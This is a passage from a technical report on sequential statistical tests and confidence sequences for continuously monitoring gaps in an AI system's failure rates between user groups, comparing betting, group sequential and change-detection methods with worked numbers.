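Suppose the observed failure rates are 27.2% and 19% after both 250 and 1,000 pairs. The table gives the half-widths of the 95% intervals around the observed gap of 8.2 points, as calculated for this report. The mixture and asymptotic rows use ρ = 30, which is best at about 250 pairs. The betting row uses stakes spread evenly over λ from 0 to 0.5 in each direction instead of the formula for λₜ.

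| Interval | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, valid at one sample size | ±7.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| Asymptotic sequence | ±11.4 | ±5.9 |
| Betting sequence | ±11.2 | ±6.0 |
| Normal mixture | ±19.2 | ±9.9 |
| Stitched boundary | ±25.6 | ±13.0 |
| Empirical-Bernstein formula | ±28.6 | ±11.2 |

After 250 pairs, the ordinary interval runs from 0.8 to 15.6 points and the asymptotic sequence from −3.2 to 19.6. After 1,000 pairs, the ordinary interval runs from 4.5 to 11.9 points and the asymptotic sequence from 2.3 to 14.1. The sequence is about 1.5 to 1.6 times as wide because it allows looking at any time.

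The asymptotic sequence is much narrower than those from the explicit exact formulas, but the betting sequence is as narrow here, and its guarantee is exact from the first pair. So betting looks like the better default for yes-or-no scores. Finding the ends of the betting interval requires a computer but takes very little time.

### Above the tolerance, below it or not yet known

An interval supports three decisions. If its lower end is above the tolerance ε, the gap is too large. If its upper end is below ε, the gap is acceptably small. If the interval contains ε, the result is still inconclusive. With a tolerance of two points, the asymptotic interval in the running example contains ε after 250 pairs and lies entirely above it after 1,000.

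Failing to reject equal treatment can't support the second decision. After only 100 pairs with the same observed rates, the asymptotic interval would run from about −10 to 27 points, which includes zero but also includes large gaps. To claim that the gap is small, an operator needs the reversed test, which amounts to checking whether the upper end of the interval is below the tolerance. Even if the operator keeps checking until the result looks favorable, the chance of ever certifying a gap that is really above the tolerance is at most 5%.

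That 5% limits the total chance of a wrong decision in either direction, since neither error can happen while the interval contains the true gap. The limit also holds for every tolerance at once, so a company that accepts a gap of two points and a regulator that accepts five can use the same interval, and either may choose its tolerance after seeing the data. In the running example after 1,000 pairs, the company would find a violation and the regulator would be undecided.

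Certifying a small gap requires a large sample. If both groups had a failure rate of 19% and the observed gap were zero, the asymptotic interval would need about 9,000 pairs to fall within two percentage points of zero. Setting ρ for the larger sample size would reduce this to about 7,100. When the true gap is close to the tolerance, as in several of the audits by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the interval may not settle whether the gap is within tolerance in any practical amount of time, but it still shows which gaps are possible.

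If the gap is constant, the monitor can keep only the values that appear in every interval so far. This running intersection is never wider than the latest interval and has the same guarantee. But if the gap drifts, the intersection can exclude the current gap or become empty. Howard and colleagues consider it more sensible to use the latest interval alone in that case. Xu starts sequences in different months and treats an empty intersection between them as a sign that a loan model's behaviour has changed.

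### Why early alarms exaggerate the gap

A monitor who stops at the first alarm tends to overestimate the gap, because an early alarm requires an unusually large observed difference. In the running example, the asymptotic interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is at least about 18.5 points after 100 pairs, or 11.4 points after 250. If an alarm occurs before about 490 pairs, the observed gap is larger than the true gap of 8.2 points.

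The exaggeration is still considerable when averaged over all stopping times. For the earlier SPRT, which stops only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, a diffusion approximation shows that the observed gap at the alarm exceeds the true gap by about one third (1/ln 20) on average, so a true gap of 8.2 points would appear as about 11. A stricter α reduces this bias because the test has to run longer.

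The interval remains valid because its guarantee allows for stopping at a favourable moment. If the monitor stops after 250 pairs with an observed gap of 12 points, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 23 and still contains 8.2. A report should therefore give the whole interval, not just the observed gap. However, the 95% applies across all monitoring runs, not within the subset that stops early. If there is no gap, every alarm comes with an interval that excludes the true value of zero, although at most 5% of such systems ever trigger an alarm.

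A monitor who needs a single estimate of the gap can keep collecting data after the alarm. The confidence sequence remains valid, and the observed gap will usually move back towards the true one. An estimate that uses only pairs collected after the alarm, with the number of pairs fixed in advance, is free of this bias.

### Following several measures together

*On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (Denoodt, Hess and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting sequence to several averages, so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The simplest way to get this joint guarantee is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α among the measures, just as testing for gaps in both directions halved α and raised the threshold from 20 to 40.

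Their "portfolio" instead averages the wealth across measures and rejects a combination of candidate values when the average reaches 20. With ten measures, the portfolio's region had up to 50% less volume than Bonferroni's. But the region has no simple shape, and mapping it on a grid would take about 10³⁴ evaluations. Denoodt and colleagues therefore enclose it in shapes that are easier to calculate, including a box that is never larger than the Bonferroni region and takes no more computation.

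For separate intervals, the box is only a tiny improvement on Bonferroni. In a simulated comparison of two websites on ten measures, both methods detected a real difference after 178 batches of visits. When there was no difference, the box stopped after 398 batches and Bonferroni after 399. Earlier multivariate methods took more than 5,000 batches or reached no decision within 10,000.

Denoodt and colleagues stop without finding a difference when the volume of the region is small enough, but a region can have a small volume and still be wide for one measure. In a fairness audit, a monitor who wants to certify that every gap is small should compare each measure's interval with the tolerance for that measure.

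They also compared two models that predict high incomes on the Adult data, a logistic regression and a newer model based on decision trees. The six measures were overall accuracy, a score for the quality of the predicted probabilities, and accuracy for women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. Accuracy within a group is hard to estimate directly because a batch may contain few or no members of that group. For women, the method therefore tracks two averages over everyone, the gain in the share of people who are women and correctly classified and the share of people who are women. Dividing the first by the second gives the gain in accuracy for women. The smallest and largest quotients that the intervals for these two averages allow are the ends of the new interval, which has the same joint guarantee.

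The sequence detected an improvement in overall accuracy after about 356 batches of 32 people. After all 509 batches, the interval for the gain was 0.6 to 3.7 points, while the earlier methods remained inconclusive. For women, the interval included losses of up to 4 points. Denoodt and colleagues treat this as a possible decline to investigate, but women's measured accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.8%, so the result belongs in the "not yet known" category. This interval also compares two models within one group. A monitor of quality gaps would instead subtract one group's accuracy from another's under the same model.

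Batching probably made detection slower than necessary, because the cap on the stake limits how much one batch can multiply wealth, however many people it contains. With the measured gain of 2.24 points, a bet at the cap would need roughly 350 batches to reach its threshold, close to the 356 observed. The same effect appears in the website simulation, where increasing the batch size from 50 to 800 visits barely changed the Bonferroni stopping time (171 and 176 batches), so the visits needed for each version of the site rose from 8,550 to 140,800. A monitor using a betting sequence should therefore score responses in pairs or small batches.

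## How many responses a small gap takes, and what the freedom to stop costs

While a confidence sequence still contains the tolerance, the monitor has to keep collecting pairs, which can take a long time when the gap is small. In the running example, a betting test with the best possible stake detects the gap of 8.2 percentage points after about 317 pairs on average, but would need about 18,800 to detect a gap of one point.

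### The main rule

Each pair adds ln(1 + λD) to log wealth, where D = X − Y is the difference between the two scores. For small stakes, this is close to λD − λ²D²/2, which has an average of

λΔ − λ²σ²/2

where σ² is the average of D². Growth is fastest at λ = Δ/σ², where log wealth gains about Δ²/(2σ²) per pair. The alarm comes when log wealth reaches ln(1/α), so by Wald's identity the average wait is about

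2σ² ln(1/α) / Δ²

For yes-or-no scores, D² is 1 when exactly one response in the pair is flawed and 0 otherwise. σ² is therefore the share of pairs with exactly one flawed response, 35.9% in the running example. The rule gives 320 pairs, and the exact logarithms give 317.

Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the wait. Lowering α from 5% to 1% lengthens the wait much less, from an average of 317 pairs to 487 in the running example. A low failure rate shortens the wait because fewer pairs differ by chance. If 2% of the comparison group's responses and 3% of the target group's were flawed, the one-point gap would take about 2,900 pairs to detect instead of 18,800.

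The table applies this arithmetic to several gaps, with a failure rate of 19% in the comparison group and α = 5%. All the tests are one-sided and can detect only a higher failure rate in the target group. In the "stake unknown" column, the test spreads its initial wealth evenly over stakes from 0 to 0.5.

| Gap | Average pairs, best stake known | Average pairs, stake unknown | Pairs in a fixed test with 80% power |
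|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 points | 317 | 410 | 324 |
| 4.1 | 1,185 | 1,810 | 1,220 |
| 3 | 2,170 | 3,560 | 2,240 |
| 1 | 18,800 | 38,200 | 19,400 |

Not knowing the best stake adds 29% to the wait to detect the largest gap and doubles the wait for the smallest. Only the wealth on stakes close to the best one grows quickly. As the gap shrinks, the range of good stakes narrows, so a smaller share of the initial wealth is on them.

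### Upper and lower bounds

Chugg and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average wait when Online Newton Step chooses the stake:

E[τ] ≲ (1/Δ²) ln(1/(Δ²α))

Here τ is the number of pairs at the alarm, and ≲ means that the bound leaves out a constant factor. They compare this upper bound with a lower bound from Shekhar and Ramdas, σ² ln(1/α)/Δ², which also leaves out a constant factor. Both bounds grow with 1/Δ², as the main rule does. The upper bound has an extra Δ² inside the logarithm, which raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 8.0 in the running example. It also omits σ², so it doesn't show that rare flaws shorten the wait.

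A sharper lower bound comes from Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. They consider every test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α and is certain to detect any real gap eventually. The average wait of such a test is at least

ln(1/α) / KL_inf

where KL_inf is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the closest distribution that the null hypothesis allows. In the running example, the closest such distribution gives both groups a failure rate of 23.1%. The divergence is 0.0095 per pair, so no such test can average fewer than about 315 pairs. The best bet on the difference comes very close to this limit. Only a test that sometimes gives up can be shorter on average, as Wald's test is at 200 pairs.

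This limit is out of reach when the gap may be arbitrarily small and nobody knows its size. Agrawal and colleagues show that with α fixed, the average wait for almost all gaps in a series that shrinks towards zero must then be at least of order

(1/KL_inf) ln ln(1/KL_inf)

The proof uses a series of gaps, each much smaller than the one before. For each gap, the test usually stops within some range of sample sizes, and these ranges don't overlap. If the test stops quickly for one of the gaps, it must also have some chance of stopping in the same range when there is no gap, because so few observations can't reliably distinguish the two cases. These chances add up across the series, and their total can't exceed α. Each chance must therefore be very small, so the test needs more observations before it can stop.

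The extra factor, ln ln(1/KL_inf), grows extremely slowly as the gap shrinks, from about 1.5 for a gap of 8.2 points to 2.6 for a tenth of a point. A monitor who expects very small gaps can approach the bound by putting more of the initial wealth on very small stakes instead of spreading it evenly. Agrawal and colleagues construct a single test that attains both bounds. Their results assume independent observations from one distribution, so they describe the wait under good conditions.

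### Why the average is not a sample size

In the table, 317 is the betting test's average number of pairs over many monitoring runs, while the fixed test uses 324 pairs in every run. The fixed test also misses the gap 20% of the time, whereas the betting test eventually detects it every time. The slightly lower average therefore doesn't show that continuous monitoring requires no extra data.

The betting test's average wait and the fixed test's sample size are close only because of the chosen level and power. The average wait is proportional to 2 ln(1/α), which is 5.99 at the 5% level. The fixed sample size is proportional to (z_α + z_β)², where z_α and z_β are the normal thresholds for the level and the power. At the 5% level and 80% power, this is 6.18. With 90% power, the fixed test would need 448 pairs, while the betting test's average wait would still be 317.

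Detection times also vary widely. By a diffusion approximation, about half of the alarms in the running example come within 250 pairs, and nearly one in ten within the first 100. But one in ten takes more than about 650 pairs, and one in a hundred more than 1,300. In the slow runs, the comparison group happens to have several more flaws than expected early on, so the bettor loses money and needs many more pairs to recover it.

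Polson and colleagues prove that for likelihood-ratio tests, the average stopping time grows with ln(1/α), while the spread of stopping times grows only with the square root of ln(1/α). Detection times therefore vary less, relative to their average, when α is smaller. In the running example, the standard deviation is about 80% of the average at α = 5% and a little over 50% at α = 0.1%.

A team that plans for the average of 317 pairs would detect the gap only about 63% of the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 470 pairs, 45% more than the fixed test needs, and this assumes that the monitor already uses the best stake.

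### Tolerances and small groups

A tolerance of ε replaces Δ in the rule with Δ − ε. In the running example, a tolerance of two points raises the average wait from 317 pairs to about 550. With five points, the wait is about 2,060 pairs, 6.5 times as long as with no tolerance, and with seven points it is about 14,600. Chugg and colleagues' upper bound changes in the same way. These longer waits explain why so many of the audits by Pitsiorlas and colleagues ended inconclusively when the gap was only two or three points above the tolerance.

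In live traffic, the smaller group's share of requests limits how quickly pairs accumulate. If the target group makes 1% of requests, collecting 317 pairs takes about 32,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, that would take about a month, while testing for a one-point gap would take more than five years.

The monitor can shorten the wait by using the surplus of comparison-group responses. With the block e-value of Turner and colleagues, using four comparison responses for every target response reduces the average number of target responses needed from about 315 to 192. Using all 99 available reduces it to about 152, or about 15,200 requests. Extra comparison data can cut the wait by about half at most, because it doesn't reduce the noise in the target group's own responses.

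However, the judge has to score every response in a block. Pairs require about 630 scores, blocks with four comparison responses about 960, and blocks with 99 about 15,200. If a human expert does the scoring, three or four comparison responses per block is probably a sensible compromise.

### What each design can detect by a fixed date

Suppose a regulator wants an answer after 324 pairs. The table compares four one-sided tests in the running example, all with α = 5%. It shows the z statistic that would trigger an alarm at pair 324, the probability of an alarm by then, and the number of pairs needed to raise that probability to 80%. The group sequential and betting figures are approximate.

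| Test | z needed at pair 324 | Power by pair 324 | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.64 | 80% | 324 |
| Group sequential, five O'Brien-Fleming looks | 1.75 | 79% | 335 |
| Betting, best stake known | 2.45 | 64% | 470 |
| Betting, stake unknown | 2.74 | 53% | 600 |

The group sequential test loses almost no power and would stop after about 250 pairs on average if the gap exists. The betting tests have less power because they reserve part of α for every later date, including dates long after the regulator's deadline. The α reserved for dates after the deadline is wasted if the regulator never looks at the later data.

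The betting tests can continue after pair 324, though, when the other two have used all of α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in the evaluation of public programs. At any one date, its anytime-valid tests had less power than a fixed test planned for that date. But a single anytime-valid test had its stated power at every date, while a fixed test had its stated power only at the date it was planned for.

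### The claim that anytime validity is free

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that the freedom to stop need not reduce power. They begin with figures much like those in the table. With 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, an ordinary z-test rejects a mean of zero 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood-ratio test that uses the true mean rejects by the 100th observation 79% of the time, and one that has to estimate the mean as data arrive does so only 47% of the time.

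They then turn the z-test into an anytime-valid test. After every observation, they calculate the probability that the z-test will reject at the planned end, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis holds for the remaining observations. This probability starts at α and ends at 1 if the z-test rejects or 0 if it doesn't, so the new test has exactly the z-test's 91% power at the planned end. Under the null hypothesis, the probability's expected value stays at α whatever rule the analyst uses to decide when to stop, which is Koning and van Meer's condition for anytime validity. Dividing the probability by α gives an e-value.

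For the fixed test with 324 pairs, the running probability is

Φ((z√t − 1.645) / √(1 − t))

where t is the fraction of the pairs collected so far and z is the ordinary test statistic at that point. If the observed gap stayed at exactly 8.2 points, the probability would be 0.285 after 162 pairs and 0.97 after 292.

A probability of 0.285 is not yet an alarm. If the monitor has to stop there, the traditional option is to raise an alarm at random with a probability of 28.5%. Koning and van Meer propose the more useful option of treating 0.285 as the significance level of a new test on later data. This is equivalent to multiplying the e-values of two successive audits, so the two tests together still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

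But the guarantee of no lost power applies only at the planned end. Koning and van Meer note that power in a sequential setting has to refer to a particular time, and that another test may have more power earlier or later. If a monitor reaches pair 324 without an alarm, the running probability is 0 and stays there. The equivalent wealth is also 0, so no later evidence can raise an alarm without a new allowance of α. This is a serious drawback for a deployed assistant, which has no planned end.

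Stopping early with a definite alarm can slightly raise the false-alarm rate, even when the final sample size is fixed in advance. In Koning and van Meer's example, the probability that the test would end in an alarm was above 0.999 from the 78th observation onwards, but it could still have fallen to 0 by the hundredth. An older method called stochastic curtailment raises the alarm as soon as this probability passes a threshold γ. Its false-alarm rate is at most α/γ, or 5.3% with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.95.

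The method in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) further reduces the extra sample needed for the freedom to stop early. It runs the final test at 95% of α, which is 4.75% here, and uses simulations to set the threshold for early alarms so that the total false-alarm rate is 5%. This lowers power by about half a percentage point, but increasing the maximum sample by about 2% restores it. When the null hypothesis is false, the method typically saves 20% to 25% of the observations on average. In a replay of a stroke trial with 19,397 patients, it would have needed seven of the 15 months shown to detect aspirin's effect on survival.

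Holmes and Walker report that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test's power. In their main example, the fixed test had a power of 0.90, their own test had 0.91 with a slightly larger maximum sample size, and a representative e-value test had only 0.44. A likelihood-ratio test that used the true effect size would have had about 0.79 in the same setting, so most of the e-value test's shortfall comes from not knowing the effect size rather than from the freedom to stop. The "stake unknown" row above is consistent with their estimate, since 600 pairs is nearly twice 324.

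The disagreement is mostly about what counts as lost efficiency. Letting the monitor stop at any time loses little or no efficiency if monitoring has a known end and only power at that end matters. The loss is larger if the test is open-ended or the size of the gap is unknown.

### Comparisons on experimentation platforms

Companies that test changes to websites and apps have compared these designs on real data, but their comparisons hold different things constant.

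*Always Valid Inference* compares the mixture SPRT with fixed tests on more than 40,000 client experiments from a commercial platform. For each experiment, the study treated the observed effect as the true one and calculated the fixed sample size needed to detect it with 80% power. Both tests used a 10% significance level. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner but could also take two to three times as long. The comparison favors the fixed test because its sample size is based on the effect size, which a real analyst doesn't know in advance.

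When the assumed effect was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter than the fixed one. In the running example, the true gap is 8.2 points. A monitor who planned for a gap of 4.1 points would commit to 1,220 pairs, although a bet with an unknown stake detects the true gap after about 410 pairs on average. A monitor who planned for 12.3 points would stop after about 150 pairs and have only a 52% chance of detecting the gap.

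*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares fixed and anytime-valid tests at the same sample size. A fixed test with α = 1% needs 2,676 observations to reach 95% power at the smallest effect of interest, and the anytime-valid test has 73% power with that many observations. This study, too, found that the sequential test was much faster when the true effect was larger than the planned minimum. Adobe uses asymptotic confidence sequences on its platform. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) also reports advantages over fixed tests in thousands of real experiments.

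The most recent comparison favors group sequential designs. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) replaced a fixed 14-day test at Meta with a design with daily analyses from the fifth day. They required a false-positive rate of at most 10% and power of at least 80%, and let the maximum length vary. On about 2,000 real experiments, the average length fell by 43.1%, to 7.97 days. In simulations, it fell by 41.7% with a maximum of 17 days and by 34.5% with a maximum of 14.

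We couldn't expect the same saving from a deployed monitor. Perini and colleagues average over experiments with and without a real effect, and their design also stops early when success looks unlikely, which doesn't suit a system that is still in use. They call always-valid tests overly conservative when there is a deadline, which agrees with the table above. However, they leave a direct comparison to a later version of their paper.

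Perini and colleagues also note that their approach's guarantees hold only if people act on the result at once, but experiment owners often wait to check other measures first. If owners continue after a signal to give up, the test has more chances to produce a false positive, so Perini and colleagues recommend that software enforce the stopping rule. Betting tests don't need this enforcement, because their false-alarm limit covers every later look.

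A group sequential test or Holmes and Walker's method is therefore the better choice for a one-off audit with a deadline and a fixed budget. If a system stays in use indefinitely, the extra pairs an anytime-valid test needs seem worth collecting, especially since nobody knows the size of the gap in advance.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The wait is proportional to σ²/Δ², so a monitor can shorten it by reducing the noise within pairs, which matched prompts do well. If they reduced the share of pairs with exactly one flawed response to 20%, as in the earlier example, the average wait would fall from 317 pairs to about 173. Matched prompts also solve the problem of a small target group, because the monitor can generate as many target-group responses as the budget allows.

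In live traffic, the monitor can instead adjust for what is known about each request before the response arrives, such as programming language or task length. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models* shows how to combine regression adjustment with continuous monitoring. The adjustment subtracts a predicted score from the actual one, so only the unpredictable part counts as noise. If the predictions explained 30% of the variance, the number of pairs needed would fall by about 30%, to roughly 220. The gain may be smaller in practice because it is hard to predict which responses will contain a vulnerability. The adjustment helps little with matched prompts, since both requests in a pair already describe the same task.

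Results from earlier audits can reduce the delay from not knowing the best stake. A monitor who expected a gap of 3 to 13 points could spread the initial wealth over stakes from 0.1 to 0.35, which would shorten the average wait in the running example from 410 pairs to about 350. But if the true gap were only one point, all of these stakes would be too large. Each would lose money on average, and the test would probably never raise an alarm.

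Correcting for overshoot, the amount by which wealth exceeds the threshold at the alarm, saves less. In simulations with normal data, Fischer and Ramdas's correction saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations when the effect was known and 6.3% to 13.9% when the test estimated it from the data. The savings were largest for strong effects, where a single observation can multiply wealth many times. A small gap in yes-or-no scores moves wealth in small steps, so the overshoot is small. In the running example, it adds only about ten pairs to the average wait of 317, so the correction could save at most about 3%.

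## Gaps that begin late, come and go, or affect few requests

The waiting times so far assume a gap that exists from the first pair and affects every kind of request. In a deployed system, a gap may begin with a model update months after monitoring started, appear only at certain hours, or affect only one kind of task. Such gaps don't cause extra false alarms, but they can take many times longer to detect.

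### What a long fair period costs

Suppose both groups have a failure rate of 19% for the first 500 pairs, and the target group's rate then rises to 27.2%. A bettor who stakes a fixed share of 0.229 wins and loses about 77 times each during the fair period. One win and one loss together reduce wealth by 5.2%, so wealth typically falls to about 0.016. It must then grow about 1,260-fold to reach 20, instead of 20-fold. This takes about 755 pairs on average, compared with 317 for a test that starts when the gap does. Each fair pair adds about 0.88 pairs to the later delay, so after a year of monitoring a fair system, the test could take most of another year to detect a change.

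A monitor can lose less by betting less while there is no gap. If the initial wealth is spread evenly over stakes from 0 to 0.5, the wealth on tiny stakes barely shrinks, and total wealth after 500 fair pairs is typically about 0.20. But the wealth on tiny stakes also grows slowly once the gap begins, so the monitor still needs about 740 pairs to detect it. Spreading the wealth helps only after longer fair periods.

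Online Newton Step behaves in much the same way. It keeps the stake near zero while the groups are equal, but each correction shrinks as data accumulate. After 5,000 fair pairs, a single informative pair moves the stake by only about 0.0014, so the algorithm needs hundreds of them to build up a useful bet. Chugg and colleagues prove a bound for a gap that begins at time n and never falls below Δ afterwards:

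E[τ] ≲ n + (1/Δ²) ln(1/(Δ²α))

They conclude that the algorithm's reliance on past data worsens the rate of detection by at most a constant factor. However, the omitted constant also multiplies n, so the bound allows the delay after the change to grow in proportion to the fair period before it.

Scheduled restarts work better. The monitor starts a new test every 500 pairs and gives test number k a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the initial wealth, which it sets aside until that test begins. The shares never total more than 1, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the combined wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The table gives the approximate number of pairs between the start of an 8.2-point gap and the alarm.

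| Fair pairs before the gap | Fixed stake of 0.229 | Stakes spread from 0 to 0.5 | New test every 500 pairs, stake of 0.229 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317 | 410 | 390 |
| 500 | 755 | 740 | 510 |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 1,850 | 830 |
| 50,000 | 44,100 | 5,700 | 1,290 |

The last column assumes that the gap begins just as a new test starts. Otherwise the delay can be up to about 230 pairs longer.

### Starting a new test at every pair

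Change detection methods start a new test at every pair, which is as often as a test can be restarted. Of the two classic methods, CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the test with the strongest evidence, while the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the evidence from all of them.

Neither method has to store the separate tests. If e is the multiplier for the latest pair, here 1 + λ(X − Y), the monitor updates a single number:

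CUSUM: new value = e × max(old value, 1)

Shiryaev-Roberts: new value = e × (old value + 1)

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts both start at zero. In CUSUM, when the old test's wealth is below 1, the maximum replaces it with 1, the wealth of a test that starts now. In Shiryaev-Roberts, the added 1 is the initial wealth of the newest test. The table shows both over six pairs with a stake of 0.23, where the first two pairs are losses.

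| Flawed response | Multiplier | Test begun at pair 1 | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group's | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Comparison group's | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Target group's | 1.23 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 2.91 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 3.91 |
| Target group's | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.51 | 6.03 |
| Target group's | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 8.65 |

After the sixth pair, the original test has barely recovered its losses. The CUSUM value is 1.86, which is the wealth of the test that began at the third pair.

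These numbers are not e-values, because the monitor puts in another unit of money at every pair. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, replace the e-value's condition with one that allows for this. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that satisfies, as long as no change has occurred,

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum meets the condition because each test has an expected wealth of at most 1 when the monitor stops, and the number of tests begun by then is τ. CUSUM meets it because it never exceeds the sum.

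If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold c, then M is at least c at the alarm, so the expected number of pairs before a false alarm, called the average run length, is also at least c. A Shiryaev-Roberts monitor on a fair system will certainly raise a false alarm eventually, so this guarantee replaces the limit on false alarms over the monitor's whole life. The familiar threshold of 20 would be far too low, because it guarantees an average of only 20 pairs before a false alarm.

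*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that average run length is also a weak guarantee because it permits false alarms concentrated near the start. A rule that raises an alarm at the first pair half the time, and otherwise waits for 200,000 pairs, has an average run length of 100,000. The e-detector condition excludes such rules. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, under that condition, the probability of a false alarm within m observations is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 100,000, a fair system has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm in its first 5,000 pairs.

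### The price of a long run length

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) bounds the delay by noting that one of the many tests began exactly when the gap did, and that the combined monitor stops no later than that test would on its own. In the running example, that test needs about ln(100,000)/0.0095, or roughly 1,200 pairs, to reach a threshold of 100,000. This is nearly four times the 317 pairs needed at a threshold of 20, but it is the same whether the gap begins after a week or five years.

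Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that as the required average run length γ grows, the worst average delay of any detector is at least about ln(γ)/KL_inf. Here KL_inf is the distance between the true distribution and the null hypothesis, which also limited ordinary tests. Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector for bounded scores that attains this minimum delay. Raising γ tenfold therefore adds about 240 pairs to the delay in the running example.

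For a small gap and a realistic γ, though, the actual delay can be well below the formula's value. By a diffusion approximation, the Shiryaev-Roberts sum reaches 100,000 after about 670 pairs, because many tests that began shortly after the change contribute to it. CUSUM takes about 1,100 pairs with the same threshold, but its average run length is then around ten million pairs, far more than the guaranteed 100,000. A monitor who knew the baseline failure rate could lower CUSUM's threshold to about 700, keep an average run length of 100,000 and detect the gap in about 600 pairs. Without a known baseline, the Shiryaev-Roberts sum seems the better choice, since its average run length is never below its threshold and here exceeds it by at most 23%.

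The size of the gap is usually unknown too. Shin and colleagues show that an average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector, so a monitor can run ten with different stakes and track their average. If one of the ten has the right stake, the average is at least a tenth of that e-detector's wealth, so detecting the gap takes at most about 240 more pairs.

In their basketball example, they followed the Cleveland Cavaliers' margin of victory or defeat in every regular-season game from 2010–11 to 2017–18 and looked for a change from an average of −1 or less to one above 1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the threshold at 1,000, so false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, or about 12 seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. Graded quality scores likewise have no trustworthy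 model of how they vary. The run-length guarantee also needs no assumption about what causes the change or when it comes.

The choice between the two kinds of guarantee depends on what an alarm leads to. If it starts an internal investigation, one false alarm every 100,000 pairs may be acceptable, and an e-detector is simple and quick. If a regulator will cite the alarm as evidence, a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is easier to defend, and scheduled restarts provide it.

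### Gaps that come and go

Chugg and colleagues test the hypothesis that the groups are equal at all times against the alternative that a gap begins at some point and lasts forever. They acknowledge that neither hypothesis covers a gap confined to a finite period. They argue that requiring a test to detect every such gap would place too extreme a burden on the growth of the test's wealth. In practice, their test will detect a temporary gap if it lasts long enough, but they do not guarantee this.

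How long a gap must last to be detected depends on what came before it. With a stake of 0.229, a test that starts when the gap does has about a 40% chance of detecting it within 200 pairs. If the same 200-pair episode comes after 500 fair pairs, the chance is below 10%. Once the gap ends, the bettor starts losing again and the evidence from the episode gradually disappears.

A gap that keeps returning leaves more evidence. Suppose it is present for one week in four and so averages about two points over time. With a stake of 0.229, the test's wealth would shrink, because it grows only if the gap is present in more than 47% of pairs. With a stake of about 0.06, wealth would grow and the test would detect the gap after about 4,600 pairs. An e-detector with a large stake could instead catch a single episode, but only if the episode lasted several hundred pairs.

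A bet on the average difference cannot detect some changing gaps. Chugg and colleagues define the gap at each moment as an absolute difference, so their alternative hypothesis includes a system that treats the target group worse on odd days and the comparison group worse on even days. The average of X − Y would then be zero, and no fixed stake would make money. A monitor could detect this pattern only by changing the direction of the bet with the day, so someone would have to suspect the pattern in advance.

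### Gaps in a small share of requests

A gap that affects only some requests poses the same problem. If one in ten of the target group's responses comes from a kind of task where the failure rate is 8.2 points higher, and the rest are unaffected, the average gap is 0.82 points. The waiting time depends on the square of the average gap, so detection takes about 28,000 pairs with the best stake and nearly 60,000 with stakes spread from 0 to 0.5. With a tolerance of one point, the test could not detect the gap, because the average is within the tolerance.

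Naming the affected type of request in advance can recover most of the lost sensitivity. Chugg and colleagues' definition of fairness allows this because it can compare the groups' averages among requests that share a legitimate characteristic, such as the type of task. The monitor forms pairs within the named type and bets only on those. In the example, detection then takes 317 pairs of that type, or about 3,170 pairs of overall traffic, and the judge has to score only the 317.

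The monitor may not know which type to name. With ten candidate types, it could run one bet on each and raise an alarm when the average of the ten wealths reaches 20. Even if nine of the bets lost everything, the tenth would need to reach only 200. That takes about 560 pairs of its type, or 5,600 overall, which is still a fifth of the wait for the diluted average. The list must be complete before the data arrive, because choosing the type with the largest observed gap and then counting the same responses as evidence would bring back the false alarms of the generalized likelihood ratio. But a monitor who notices a suspicious type in old data may bet on it from then on.

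The benefit is greatest for rare, severe failures. Suppose one target-group request in a thousand contains a phrase that always leads to flawed code. The average gap is then about 0.08 points, which would take nearly three million pairs to detect. If the phrase were known, a monitor could send matched prompts with and without it and, with a stake of 0.5, detect the effect after about nine pairs. A monitor that tracks only the overall average therefore can't rule out a severe problem in a small part of the traffic, however long it has run without an alarm.

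### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A gap can begin when a model is updated, so a monitor can start a new test at each update. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduces a test for this situation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the current model and to an earlier version, scores each response from 0 to 1, and bets that the two sets of scores differ.

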